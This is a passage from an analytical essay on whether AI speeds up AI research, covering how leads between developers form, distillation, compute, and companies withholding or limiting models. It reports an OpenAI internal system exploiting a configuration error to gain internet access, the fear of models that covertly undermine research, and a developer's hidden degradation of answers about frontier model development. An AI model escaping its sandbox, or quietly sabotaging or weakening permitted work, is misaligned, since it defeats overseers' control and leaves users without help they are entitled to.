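The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table shows the threshold from the same model under the published estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite, using their assumption that research effort triples every year.

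| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research (r) | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the paper's choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With a return of 9 percent, the loop already sustains itself only if algorithms improve tenfold a year and Anthropic's staff are four times as productive, as in the last row. A return of 4 percent is too small in every row. The evidence therefore reasonably suggests that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but this conclusion depends on which of two poorly measured numbers is wrong, and by how much.

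The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. If AI added nothing to research during the first 8 of the 16 points and the whole fourfold gain came during the last 8, the recent return would be about 17 percent per point, above the paper's threshold. The abrupt rise in Anthropic's automation index between February and August fits this pattern, though the index does not measure productivity.

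Other considerations make the threshold harder to reach. If developers now spend far more compute on running research agents, research effort may be growing faster than threefold a year, and the same algorithmic progress would then imply a lower r. A shortage of chips for experiments could also stop extra research labour from having much effect.

The calculation also assumes that a better algorithm helps in the same way as more training compute. But many algorithmic gains have been much larger in big training runs than in small ones. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, even if automated researchers kept producing excellent ideas, models would stop improving until the developer built a larger cluster.

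Much of this uncertainty comes from missing data. Nobody outside the companies knows how fast their algorithms have improved since 2024, or how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish these figures, and would also like a randomised trial of how much researchers gain from a more capable model. A developer could give some teams a new model for a few weeks while others keep the old one, then compare how much each group gets done. A 15 percent difference would be hard to detect because research projects vary far more than that in length and difficulty. The trial would therefore need many teams, or two models several points apart in capability.

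## Whether faster research becomes a lasting lead

Faster research puts a developer ahead only if AI helps it more than AI helps its rivals. Suppose that all developers would progress at the same pace without AI, and that rivals can use a developer's model as soon as it goes on sale. Having the model earlier then brings the developer this much of a lead:

lead gained = (developer's speed-up − rivals' speed-up) × release gap

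The lead is an amount of progress, measured in weeks of research without AI. If a developer's internal model makes its research 1.5 times as fast, and its rivals' tools make theirs 1.2 times as fast, then over a six-week release gap the developer does nine weeks' worth of research and the rivals do 7.2, which gives the developer a lead of 1.8 weeks. With speed-ups of 10 and 5, the totals are 60 and 30 weeks, so the same gap produces a lead of 30 weeks, or about seven months.

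The developer's seven months of extra progress leaves rivals only three weeks behind once they have the model. Their research then runs ten times as fast too, so they get through 30 weeks' worth of progress in three weeks and reach each later milestone three weeks after the developer does. The table also includes a gap of 15 weeks, which is how long the general public waited for a model of Mythos Preview's class.

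| Speed-ups | Release gap | Lead, in weeks of research without AI | Rivals' delay afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 6 weeks | 1.8 | 1.2 weeks |
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 15 weeks | 4.5 | 3 weeks |
| 10 and 5 | 6 weeks | 30 | 3 weeks |
| 10 and 5 | 15 weeks | 75 | 7.5 weeks |

Under this rule, the delay can't be longer than the release gap, because even rivals who did nothing for six weeks would end up only six weeks behind. But a three-week delay would matter far more than it does now if each week brought ten weeks' worth of progress.

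The rule leaves out compounding. If the developer's speed-up rose steadily from 10 to 20 during the six weeks, it would average 15, and the lead would be 60 weeks instead of 30. The developer would also get its next internal model sooner, so its next head start would begin earlier. Compounding can happen even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

It also leaves out compute and spillover. A rival with more chips might progress 30 percent faster than the developer if neither used AI. If AI then multiplied the rival's speed by 1.2 and the developer's better model multiplied its speed by 1.5, the rival would still gain on the developer, moving at 1.56 times the developer's unaided pace. Spillover, in which a developer's advances reach its rivals, can erase an existing lead.

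### The best model a rival can use

The rule also applies only to rivals that have to wait for the developer's release, such as a university laboratory or a start-up that relies on other companies' models. A rival frontier developer has its own models, so the head start over it begins when the developer's staff first use a model and ends when the rival has something equally useful from any source.

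Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got Fable 5. But OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23, and Epoch AI scores it at 161.3 on its capabilities index, against 161.0 for Fable 5. If the index is a fair guide to usefulness in research, Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI lasted at most 58 days. With speed-ups of 1.5 for Anthropic and 1.2 for OpenAI, Anthropic would gain 17 days of progress in that time, compared with a month if the advantage had lasted all 105 days.

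Anthropic's real advantage over OpenAI was probably smaller, because OpenAI's staff presumably had GPT-5.5 Pro before its customers did. If they had it more than 58 days earlier, OpenAI was ahead all along. Keeping a research model off the market therefore mainly holds back companies that are already behind, and may have little effect on the competitors a developer worries about most.

### How long leads have lasted

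The top model in public rankings changes often. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the top place and kept it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 kept it longest, for 98 days. Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score, however small, as a change of leader, so some of these leads ended on differences that could be noise.

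A company can stay ahead for half a year or more, even though the median lead for a single model is seven weeks, because it can replace its own leading model with a better one. OpenAI held the top place for 194 days in a row when o1 displaced its own o1-mini, which had led for 96 days. It led again from April 2025 with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in succession, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it in November. The margin is often small, however. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 0.3 points between GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 amount to roughly a week of progress.

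Followers with far fewer resources have stayed within months of the leaders. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a convenient test because most of their developers have much less compute. From January to May 2026, these models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, which counts an open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer clearly better. On the same scores, the lag is six months if the open model has to score higher outright, and dividing the average gap of 8 points by the yearly rise of 14 gives about seven months.

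It is also unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI found a three-month lag in its earlier study, which ran to October 2025, so by its measure the followers have fallen slightly further behind. The UK's AI Security Institute found in its own tests that the gap had narrowed. NDTV reports that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

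Estimates for China as a whole are similar. Epoch AI reports that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that the best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the current lag at six and a half months. Estimates differ partly because developers release models in jumps, weeks or months apart. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by an analyst who writes as scaling01, explains that a follower's model usually falls between two of the leader's, and that matching it to the weaker one gives a longer lag than matching it to the stronger. The analyst prefers to fit smooth curves to both sides and compare those.

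Some accounts put China much closer. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, from The Next Web, reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026, compared with 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. A month later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which prompted Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But converting a percentage gap in test scores into months requires knowing how fast scores rise. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) also reports that a joint US and UK assessment found Kimi K3 well below the newest American models in cyber abilities.

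Under the rule, the American lead should have grown by 3.6 months if American developers had worked at a speed-up of 1.5 for a year and Chinese developers at 1.2. None of the lag estimates shows a rise of that size. Either the difference in speed-ups has been smaller, or spillover has cancelled much of its effect. The estimates also differ from one another by about as much as the expected increase, so a modest gain could go undetected.

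### Leads that rankings cannot show

All these figures count from public release. The lead inside the laboratories equals the public lead plus the time the leader had its model before release, minus the time the follower had its own. GPT-4 led publicly for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, and OpenAI had used GPT-4 for six months before its release. OpenAI's internal lead was therefore almost 18 months, minus the time Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus before releasing it, which nobody outside Anthropic knows.

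Some models enter rankings late or not at all. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that had performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition and that it did not plan to release for months, according to AI Frontiers. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate may understate the gap because leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A ranking with a new leader every seven weeks is consistent with a close race, but also with one company being well ahead internally and releasing only enough to stay near the top.

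The second possibility, in which a developer keeps its strongest model for internal use and sells weaker ones, is less likely to last because the developer gives up sales that help pay for its research. That would change if the internal model sped up research so much that the lost sales no longer mattered.

### How advances reach rivals

Releasing a product can help rivals by showing them that it can be built. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several developers followed within months, some with several times less training compute. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners seriously attempted after one had managed it.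 A developer could prevent this only by keeping the product to itself. Even after a release, a rival that understood the new method on the first day would still need perhaps three months for its own training run.

Publications are easier to stop, and frontier developers already publish less than they could. But large developers also read academic papers and study open models, so a company that has fallen slightly behind in some area may gain more from open publication than it gives away.

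People spread knowledge when they change jobs or talk at parties. Companies' main defence is high pay. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Job changes therefore spread ideas more readily among American companies than to China. They may even help the companies with the most chips, because researchers want to work where they can run experiments.

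Developers also buy from the same suppliers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes Chinese companies training on the same practice environments and specialised datasets as American ones, but paying less because they buy later. An American developer could insist on exclusive contracts, but would then have to pay for the whole dataset itself.

Theft is the most important channel for research use because only theft could give a rival the internal model itself. Under the rule, theft ends the release gap early. If a rival stole the model two weeks into a six-week gap, at speed-ups of 10 and 5, the lead would fall from 30 weeks to 10, provided the rival had the chips to make full use of the model. AI Frontiers cites a 2023 break-in at OpenAI, in which a hacker read internal discussions about how the company designs its models. It also cites a five-level security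 scale from the research organisation RAND, on which level 5 should withstand the most capable attackers. Google described its protections for Gemini 2.5 as in line with level 2. Level 5 would be very expensive, and isolating the research network would slow down the researchers whose speed it was meant to protect.

### What distillation can copy

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is the most disputed channel and the only one with large published numbers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) notes that much distillation is legitimate. Companies use it to make small versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

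Distillation lets a follower skip the part of the work that uses the most compute. American developers now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related methods, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. These methods find solutions by trial and error, and a follower can train directly on those solutions. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

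Distillation has clear limits. In Epoch AI's comparison on a harder mathematics test, DeepSeek's original R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere, and developers still seem to need to run their own reinforcement learning to get good reasoning. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, but less than tenfold.

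According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. The article also cites an estimate by Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, that the Chinese lag could almost double without distillation. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan argued that distillation does not fully explain China's progress, because it can improve a model only so far and Chinese laboratories have published innovations that American researchers recognise as real. These claims are compatible, because even if distillation shortened the lag from twelve months to six, Chinese researchers could still have made much of the progress themselves.

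Anthropic and OpenAI have moved to close an exploit that exposed their models' intermediate reasoning, and Anthropic now charges for requests that its models refuse because they look like distillation. Anthropic reports that its measures have cut the amount of output collected for distillation by 90 to 99 percent so far, though the effect may not last, and that they might cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. Based on its summer sales, that is about a billion dollars a quarter. Governments may add penalties. The US Trade Representative regards Chinese distillation as intellectual property theft, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, while advocates of open models fear that such a policy would also restrict models made without distillation.

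Rivals can't distil a model they cannot query, so they can't copy a model this way while its developer keeps it in house for research. Once the model is released, they can start copying its abilities, including some of its skill at AI research if it has any. Distillation can therefore increase how much AI speeds up the rivals' own research, as well as reduce the lead they have to make up.

### Chips

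Compute probably separates developers more than research models do at present. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Heffernan reports an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which found that a training-compute advantage of that size would imply a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation recovers about half of it. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each doubling of compute would add a little over three months to the lead before distillation.

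On that very rough conversion, the two-week lead from speed-ups of 1.5 and 1.2 is equivalent to about 9 percent more compute, which makes research use a minor advantage. The 30-week lead from speed-ups of 10 and 5 is equivalent to more than four times the compute, and an advantage of that size could outweigh most differences between rival companies.

National totals can mislead, because no single project has all of a country's chips. The forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. If China put more of its chips into one project, it could narrow the gap without acquiring any more. But China has few very large sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

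The balance shifts faster among American companies. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's rises by about a third each year. None of the leading companies has a large enough advantage in chips to secure its position, which is consistent with the frequent changes in which company leads.

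A research model is also worth more to a developer with more chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI considered this effect noticeable but not decisive, and thought it might later widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. The effect should also make a stolen model less useful to a thief with fewer chips. AI Frontiers fears that a stolen research model, combined with China's abundant energy, could reverse the balance of power. Responding to a similar argument, Qian says that electricity is of little use without advanced chips and memory, which China lacks.

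Forecasts of a longer American lead depend mostly on cutting off China's access to chips and distillation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. Anthropic claims that the US and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the loopholes in export controls and stopped distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures. The 24-month figure is far above the roughly 13 months that other analysts expect without any copying, so it seems to require either a larger gap in compute or AI that substantially speeds up research.

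### Racing against a lead nobody can see

A developer that doesn't know how fast a rival's research is going has to guess how far a delay would set it back. By the lead rule, a six-week delay might set it back two weeks against a rival with a speed-up of 1.5, but seven months against a rival with a speed-up of 10. The two rivals could look the same from outside until they released something. Even if no one is ahead, a cautious developer might plan for the worse case and cut back on testing to keep up, and rivals that see it hurrying might do the same.

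Governments have the same difficulty. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* observes that the US, China and the companies in both countries have no reason to disclose their progress or constraints, so the state of the competition becomes visible only when some event reveals it. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 was such an event.

It is hard to say how much of the racing comes from hidden leads, because visible leads seem to be enough to cause it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. Dario Amodei argued in his September 2026 essay on pacing the frontier that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and should therefore make the lead as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a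 clear answer. Chinese models have always trailed on general benchmarks, yet the belief that China is about to win persists because of its electricity, its engineers and the memory of DeepSeek. Qian's evidence is mostly conversation and argument, but if Qian is right, publishing accurate figures on internal models would calm the race less than one might hope, since people already discount the figures they have.

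Fear of China may also rest on the mistaken assumption that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American ones slowed. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that it is more useful to ask what the gap would be after a slowdown. It separates abilities that China develops with its own chips, talent and data from abilities it derives from American models and hardware. Progress in the second kind would at least partly stop if the Americans stopped supplying new material. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely. It concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

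According to ChinaTalk's analysis, if American developers kept building models but held each one back for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the true American lead would probably hold or even widen. But publicly available American models would stop improving for those first six months while Chinese developers kept releasing new ones. The American lead would appear to shrink while the policy was protecting it, and pressure to abandon the policy would probably grow.

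## How AI companies restrict and withhold research capability

A developer that saw research capability as its decisive asset would have good reason to guard it more closely than its models' other skills. It would stop rivals from using its best models to build their own, let its own researchers keep using them, and accept the lost sales. Some developers have done a little of this by limiting the help customers can get with AI research, cutting off rivals and keeping strong models in house. But a company might do any of these things for safety, to save chips or to prevent copying, so its conduct is evidence about research capability only if those reasons can't explain it.

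### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case of a company singling out AI research. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card that described a limit on "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most capable large language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic gave three examples of such work: pretraining pipelines (the systems that prepare and feed training data), the infrastructure for training one model across many chips, and the design of those chips.

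Anthropic based the limit on a concern in its February 2026 risk report that Claude might speed up other developers whose systems would be as risky as Anthropic's but who might lack equally good safeguards. It acknowledged that it was uncertain how serious the risks of faster AI development were. Its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models, but those terms restrain only customers who intend to follow them. Anthropic built the limit into the product because it hoped to avoid helping the developers most willing to break the terms.

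Fable 5 would still answer requests about frontier model development, but less well than it could, and, unusually, customers would see no notice. If they asked about hacking or biology, a weaker model would take over and they would see a notice.

Anthropic named three methods as examples. It could change the user's prompt before it reached the model, or add a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. It could also use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of weights to alter a model's behaviour without retraining all of it. Crude early prototypes made Claude fail repeatedly at reasoning and show apparent distress, which Anthropic monitors because it takes the possible welfare of its models seriously. It found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched.

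In the original card, Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been much larger than this average, but the estimate doesn't give their share of total traffic. If all the affected traffic came from organisations that together produced 0.1 percent of the total, the limit would have weakened 30 percent of the answers they received. If they produced 1 percent of the total, it would have weakened 3 percent.

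### The backlash and the visible fallback

Critics noticed the passage within hours. They included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic and open-source researchers who often don't, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected that people working on AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help. Anthropic had described a much narrower limit, but a cancer researcher who got a poor answer could not have checked whether the limit had caused it.

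The same problem would have affected anyone using Fable 5 for experiments. If a researcher asked the model to write code for a new training method and the method did badly, the cause could be a poor idea, an unintended error by the model, or an answer that Anthropic had weakened on purpose. A researcher who couldn't tell which might drop a good idea. Stix and colleagues feared this kind of damage from a model that secretly worked against its developer, but here the developer would have caused it.

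Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, made a similar point in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in Interconnects. He called a model that gets less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned", and wrote that he could not trust the best model in the world with his work.

The next day, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limit visible. On June 11, Anthropic published a revised system card that introduced the visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8.

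*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for the secrecy, which was mostly about engineering. When users can see that a safeguard has blocked them, they can rephrase the request until it gets through. A visible safeguard therefore has to be harder to evade, which takes time to get right. Users can't tell when a hidden safeguard has blocked them, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly, release the model sooner and block few harmless requests by mistake.

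This plausibly explains why a company in a hurry would hide a safeguard, and it also means that openness had a drawback. Anthropic's spokesperson warned that users might see more false alarms while the company refined its classifiers. The estimate of 0.03 percent described the hidden version, so it may not apply to the visible one. The revised description of the limit includes no traffic figure, only Anthropic's expectation that the vast majority of AI development and research would be unaffected.

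The restriction itself stayed in place. The test in which a model speeds up the code that trains a small AI system is one way to gauge what a flagged user loses. Anthropic reran it in June after fixing a fault. The model underlying Fable 5 made the code about 70 times as fast on average, while Opus 4.8, the fallback, made it about 33 times as fast. But Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements, and its best attempts came close to the best by the older Opus 4.7, which averaged about 51 times. A user who pressed Opus 4.8 to keep going might therefore recover part of the difference.

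Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. The limit was still in place in July, when Kirgis and colleagues ran their study and gave it as their reason for not testing Fable 5. It is less clear whether the limit applies to later models. In the summary of its September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic mentions limits in fields "such as biology and cybersecurity" but not AI development. However, it also left AI development out of the June card's summary while the limit was in force, so the September omission is not a sign that Anthropic removed the limit.

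### Safety and competition in the Fable 5 case

Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict its own product. He doubted that safety was the reason, because the company had openly announced its limits on hacking and biology and hidden only the one that affected people who build models. He thought Anthropic was protecting its lead, and asked why it had not used a visible classifier for AI research too. Two days later it did. Lambert gave it credit for the quick change but thought it had not fully restored trust. The revised policy weakens his argument from inconsistency, but it still keeps rivals from using the model for AI research.

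Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that even with visible restrictions, Anthropic was still letting its own staff use its best model for frontier research while denying it to others. He argued that the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more unequal. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, wrote that the episode strengthened the claim that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

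Some of Anthropic's own choices support the competitive reading. In the card's section on model welfare, it calls the limits "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic says it is worried about developers without adequate safeguards, but the AI development limit also applies to developers that have them. Vetted biologists and defenders of important software can apply to have the relevant restrictions lifted, but Anthropic describes no such exception for a rival that could show its safeguards were adequate.

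Yet Anthropic has another safety reason, which received less attention and does fit a blanket limit. It considers that Claude might have a hidden flaw that leads it to undermine research at another frontier developer. Anthropic can monitor Claude's work far better among its own staff than elsewhere, and careful rivals would be as exposed to the flaw as careless ones. In its risk assessment, Anthropic counts both the contract terms and the limit as moderate protection, because they discourage other frontier developers from relying on Fable 5 for important research. But it rates the overall risk from misaligned models as very low, so by its own assessment this can't be a strong reason for the limit.

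In the original passage, Anthropic justified the limit by citing recent models' ability to accelerate their own development. Elsewhere in the same card, however, it concluded that it saw no sustained, dramatic acceleration of its own progress that it could attribute to AI. If Mythos 5 had not dramatically sped up research inside Anthropic, withholding its help from other companies probably didn't slow them down much either. The limit could still make sense as a precaution before the danger arrives, and rivals could benefit from a less dramatic speedup.

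In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to refuse, even if some of them were competitive, and that its serious mistake was hiding the refusal. That seems about right. A company can believe its rivals are less careful and also want to stay ahead of them, and the same limit serves both concerns.

The limit cost Anthropic little, so it is also weak evidence of how much the company values research capability. If revenue were proportional to traffic, the limit would have put about $5 million at risk, or 0.03 percent of Anthropic's $16.8 billion in summer revenue. Anthropic's measures against distillation might cost about a billion dollars a quarter, roughly 200 times as much. The comparison is rough, because frontier developers may pay far more than other customers and because the backlash also did damage. Still, Anthropic seems prepared to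 give up much more money to prevent copying than it risked by refusing to help with research.

### Contracts and access between rivals

Contract terms against building competing models are normal among AI companies. When OpenAI accused Elon Musk's company xAI of breaking OpenAI's terms of service, it said that xAI's terms were similar. Anthropic's prohibition covers any competing model, whether or not its developer is careful. These terms therefore protect a company's business, although the company may also use them for safety.

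To enforce its terms of service, a developer has to notice a breach and then decide whether acting on it is worth losing the customer. In 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, after learning that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools. A frontier developer that loses access can still use its own models, so a cut-off harms it much less than it would harm a start-up with no model of its own.

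OpenAI took a similar step in a dispute over Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, which had already absorbed xAI and its Grok models, had just bought Cursor for $60 billion. OpenAI announced on August 28, 2026, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models on November 12 and would not supply future models in the meantime.

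OpenAI said it would pull its models from Cursor because it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. It said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with it after Musk took over, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Musk admitted xAI had trained its own models on OpenAI's outputs, so the dispute was partly about copying. OpenAI added that it had a new level of responsibility for how people used Astra, its upcoming model, which then raised serious cybersecurity concerns. It did not mention a fear that SpaceX would use Astra to speed up research on Grok.

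The threatened loss was small for Cursor, whose chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share at 5 percent of the tool's customers. Anthropic made the opposite choice about Cursor's new owner, SpaceX. Its co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude models in Cursor and said he was excited about Cursor's future at SpaceX. Anthropic also depends on SpaceX for chips. It would presumably have hesitated if it regarded any rival's access to its models as a serious threat to its lead.

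OpenAI then changed its mind. It let the November deadline pass, and on December 2 the companies announced a new agreement. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and gain Astra, which OpenAI had refused to supply in August. OpenAI said the agreement strengthened protections on the use of its models and their outputs but gave no details, so outsiders can't tell whether SpaceX's own engineers may use Astra for work on Grok.

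Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's guesses about the reversal. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue from a popular coding tool before selling shares to the public, and SpaceX may have wanted OpenAI as a customer for its data centres, where Anthropic reportedly spends $1.25 billion a month. Nobody has confirmed either. But OpenAI was willing to bargain over a rival's access to the most advanced model it sells, so it probably doesn't yet see such access as a decisive threat, unless the undisclosed protections are very strict.

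### Reasons to keep a model from customers

A company gives up more by withholding a whole model than by refusing a few requests, so withholding a model might reveal more about the company's priorities. But a company could have at least four motives for doing this, and each would lead to different behaviour.

| Main motive | Who would lose access | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | People who might misuse the model, and the company's own staff if the model itself is unsafe | Better safeguards |
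| Scarce compute | Customers who bring in the least money per chip | More chips, or a cheaper version of the model |
| Protection from copying | Rivals and anyone who collects answers in bulk | A reliable way to prevent copying |
| Advantage | Rivals, while the company's own researchers keep the model | Rivals with an equally good model |

Claude Mythos Preview fits the safety row best, because Anthropic held it back over its hacking ability. Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026) reports that the model had exposed thousands of unfixed flaws in common software. Two months later, once Anthropic trusted its classifiers to block hacking, it put Fable 5 on general sale. A company hoarding a research tool would not have sold it so soon. However, Anthropic's researchers kept using Mythos Preview during the wait, so the company gained whatever head start the model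 could provide, whether or not it wanted one.

Limited compute also affects releases. Anthropic brought Fable 5 to its subscription plans in stages because it expected demand to be high and hard to predict. A chip shortage gives a company reason to ration a model or charge more for it, but not to sort requests by subject, so it can explain a slow rollout much better than it explains the limit on frontier model development. A shortage might also explain why a company never sells a model that is very expensive to run, though outsiders seldom know what an unreleased model costs to run.

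OpenAI used an unreleased mathematics model to help produce proofs for hundreds of problems, Yeni Şafak reports, and published results without selling the model. Publishing proofs brings prestige and gives mathematicians something to check, while withholding the model makes distillation much harder because rivals can't query it. The same arrangement would suit a company that was worried about safety, could not afford to serve the model widely, or wanted its own researchers to have it first. The published proofs aren't enough to determine why OpenAI withheld the model.

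Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a statement of November 18, named GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it had held back because it needed more time. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended. It had earlier paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from September 20 to October 1, after an internal system exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

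That eleven-day pause interrupted OpenAI's own work as well as its plans for customers. A company seeking only an advantage would have withheld the model from the public and let its researchers keep working. The pause was short, but it is more convincing evidence of a safety motive than a delayed release alone would be.

OpenAI kept selling other strong models while it held this one back. The December agreement gave Grok Build the GPT-6 family, including Astra and Sol 6.2. OpenAI may have been concerned about this particular model, or it may have sold enough to keep its customers and kept the best for itself. The sales are consistent with both explanations, so they don't establish its motive either.

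### The case for hoarding

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that keeping the best models off the market could become the more profitable strategy. By the article's count, five, six or seven companies are at or near the frontier, including Chinese developers of open models and large firms that can afford to sell cheaply. That much competition pushes down the price of access, whereas one or two companies with a long lead could charge a large markup. As the price falls, more of the profit goes to whoever builds the best products on top of the models.

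A company with a narrow lead could then sell its newest model to everyone, including the software companies it competes with. Or it could keep the model to itself and use it to build and sell products that others could not build with older models. Anthropic and OpenAI already sell coding tools and other finished products as well as access to their models, so the second option would extend what they do now.

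This argument is commercial because the advantage it describes comes from better software products. It would apply even to a model that was no use for AI research, as long as the model was good at building things that customers want. So if a company did start hoarding, that alone would not show that it valued research capability above commercial strength.

Big Technology acknowledges that hoarding would probably destroy the companies' revenue from selling access, and considers the scenario unlikely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected it outright in an interview. He said he wanted to put the best models "in everyone's hands" and called the concentration of power through AI "terrifying". His statement is a kind of public commitment, but it is easy to make while selling models is profitable and OpenAI needs investors.

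A rough calculation suggests why companies would not keep their best models for internal research today. If Anthropic's newest model brought in a third of its summer revenue, keeping it in house for those 13 weeks would have cost up to $5.6 billion in sales, minus whatever customers spent on older models instead. If the model sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of 1.5, while rivals without it had a speed-up of 1.2, Anthropic would have gained about four weeks of progress over companies that had to wait to buy it. It would have gained less over OpenAI or Google, which have strong models of their own.

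With speed-ups of 10 and 5, the same 13 weeks would yield a lead of 65 weeks, and a company might well give up $5.6 billion for that. Developers still sell most of their best work, which fits the commercial view of the present. But this is weak evidence against the view that research capability will become decisive, because people who hold that view don't expect companies to withhold their best work until the speed-up is much larger.

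### The debate about internal-only models

By November 2026, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were also discussing whether to stop releasing their best models because of safety concerns. On November 24, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people who knew of the discussions, that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. The sources described these models as far more capable than anything on sale. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A middle option was to keep future frontier models for internal use.

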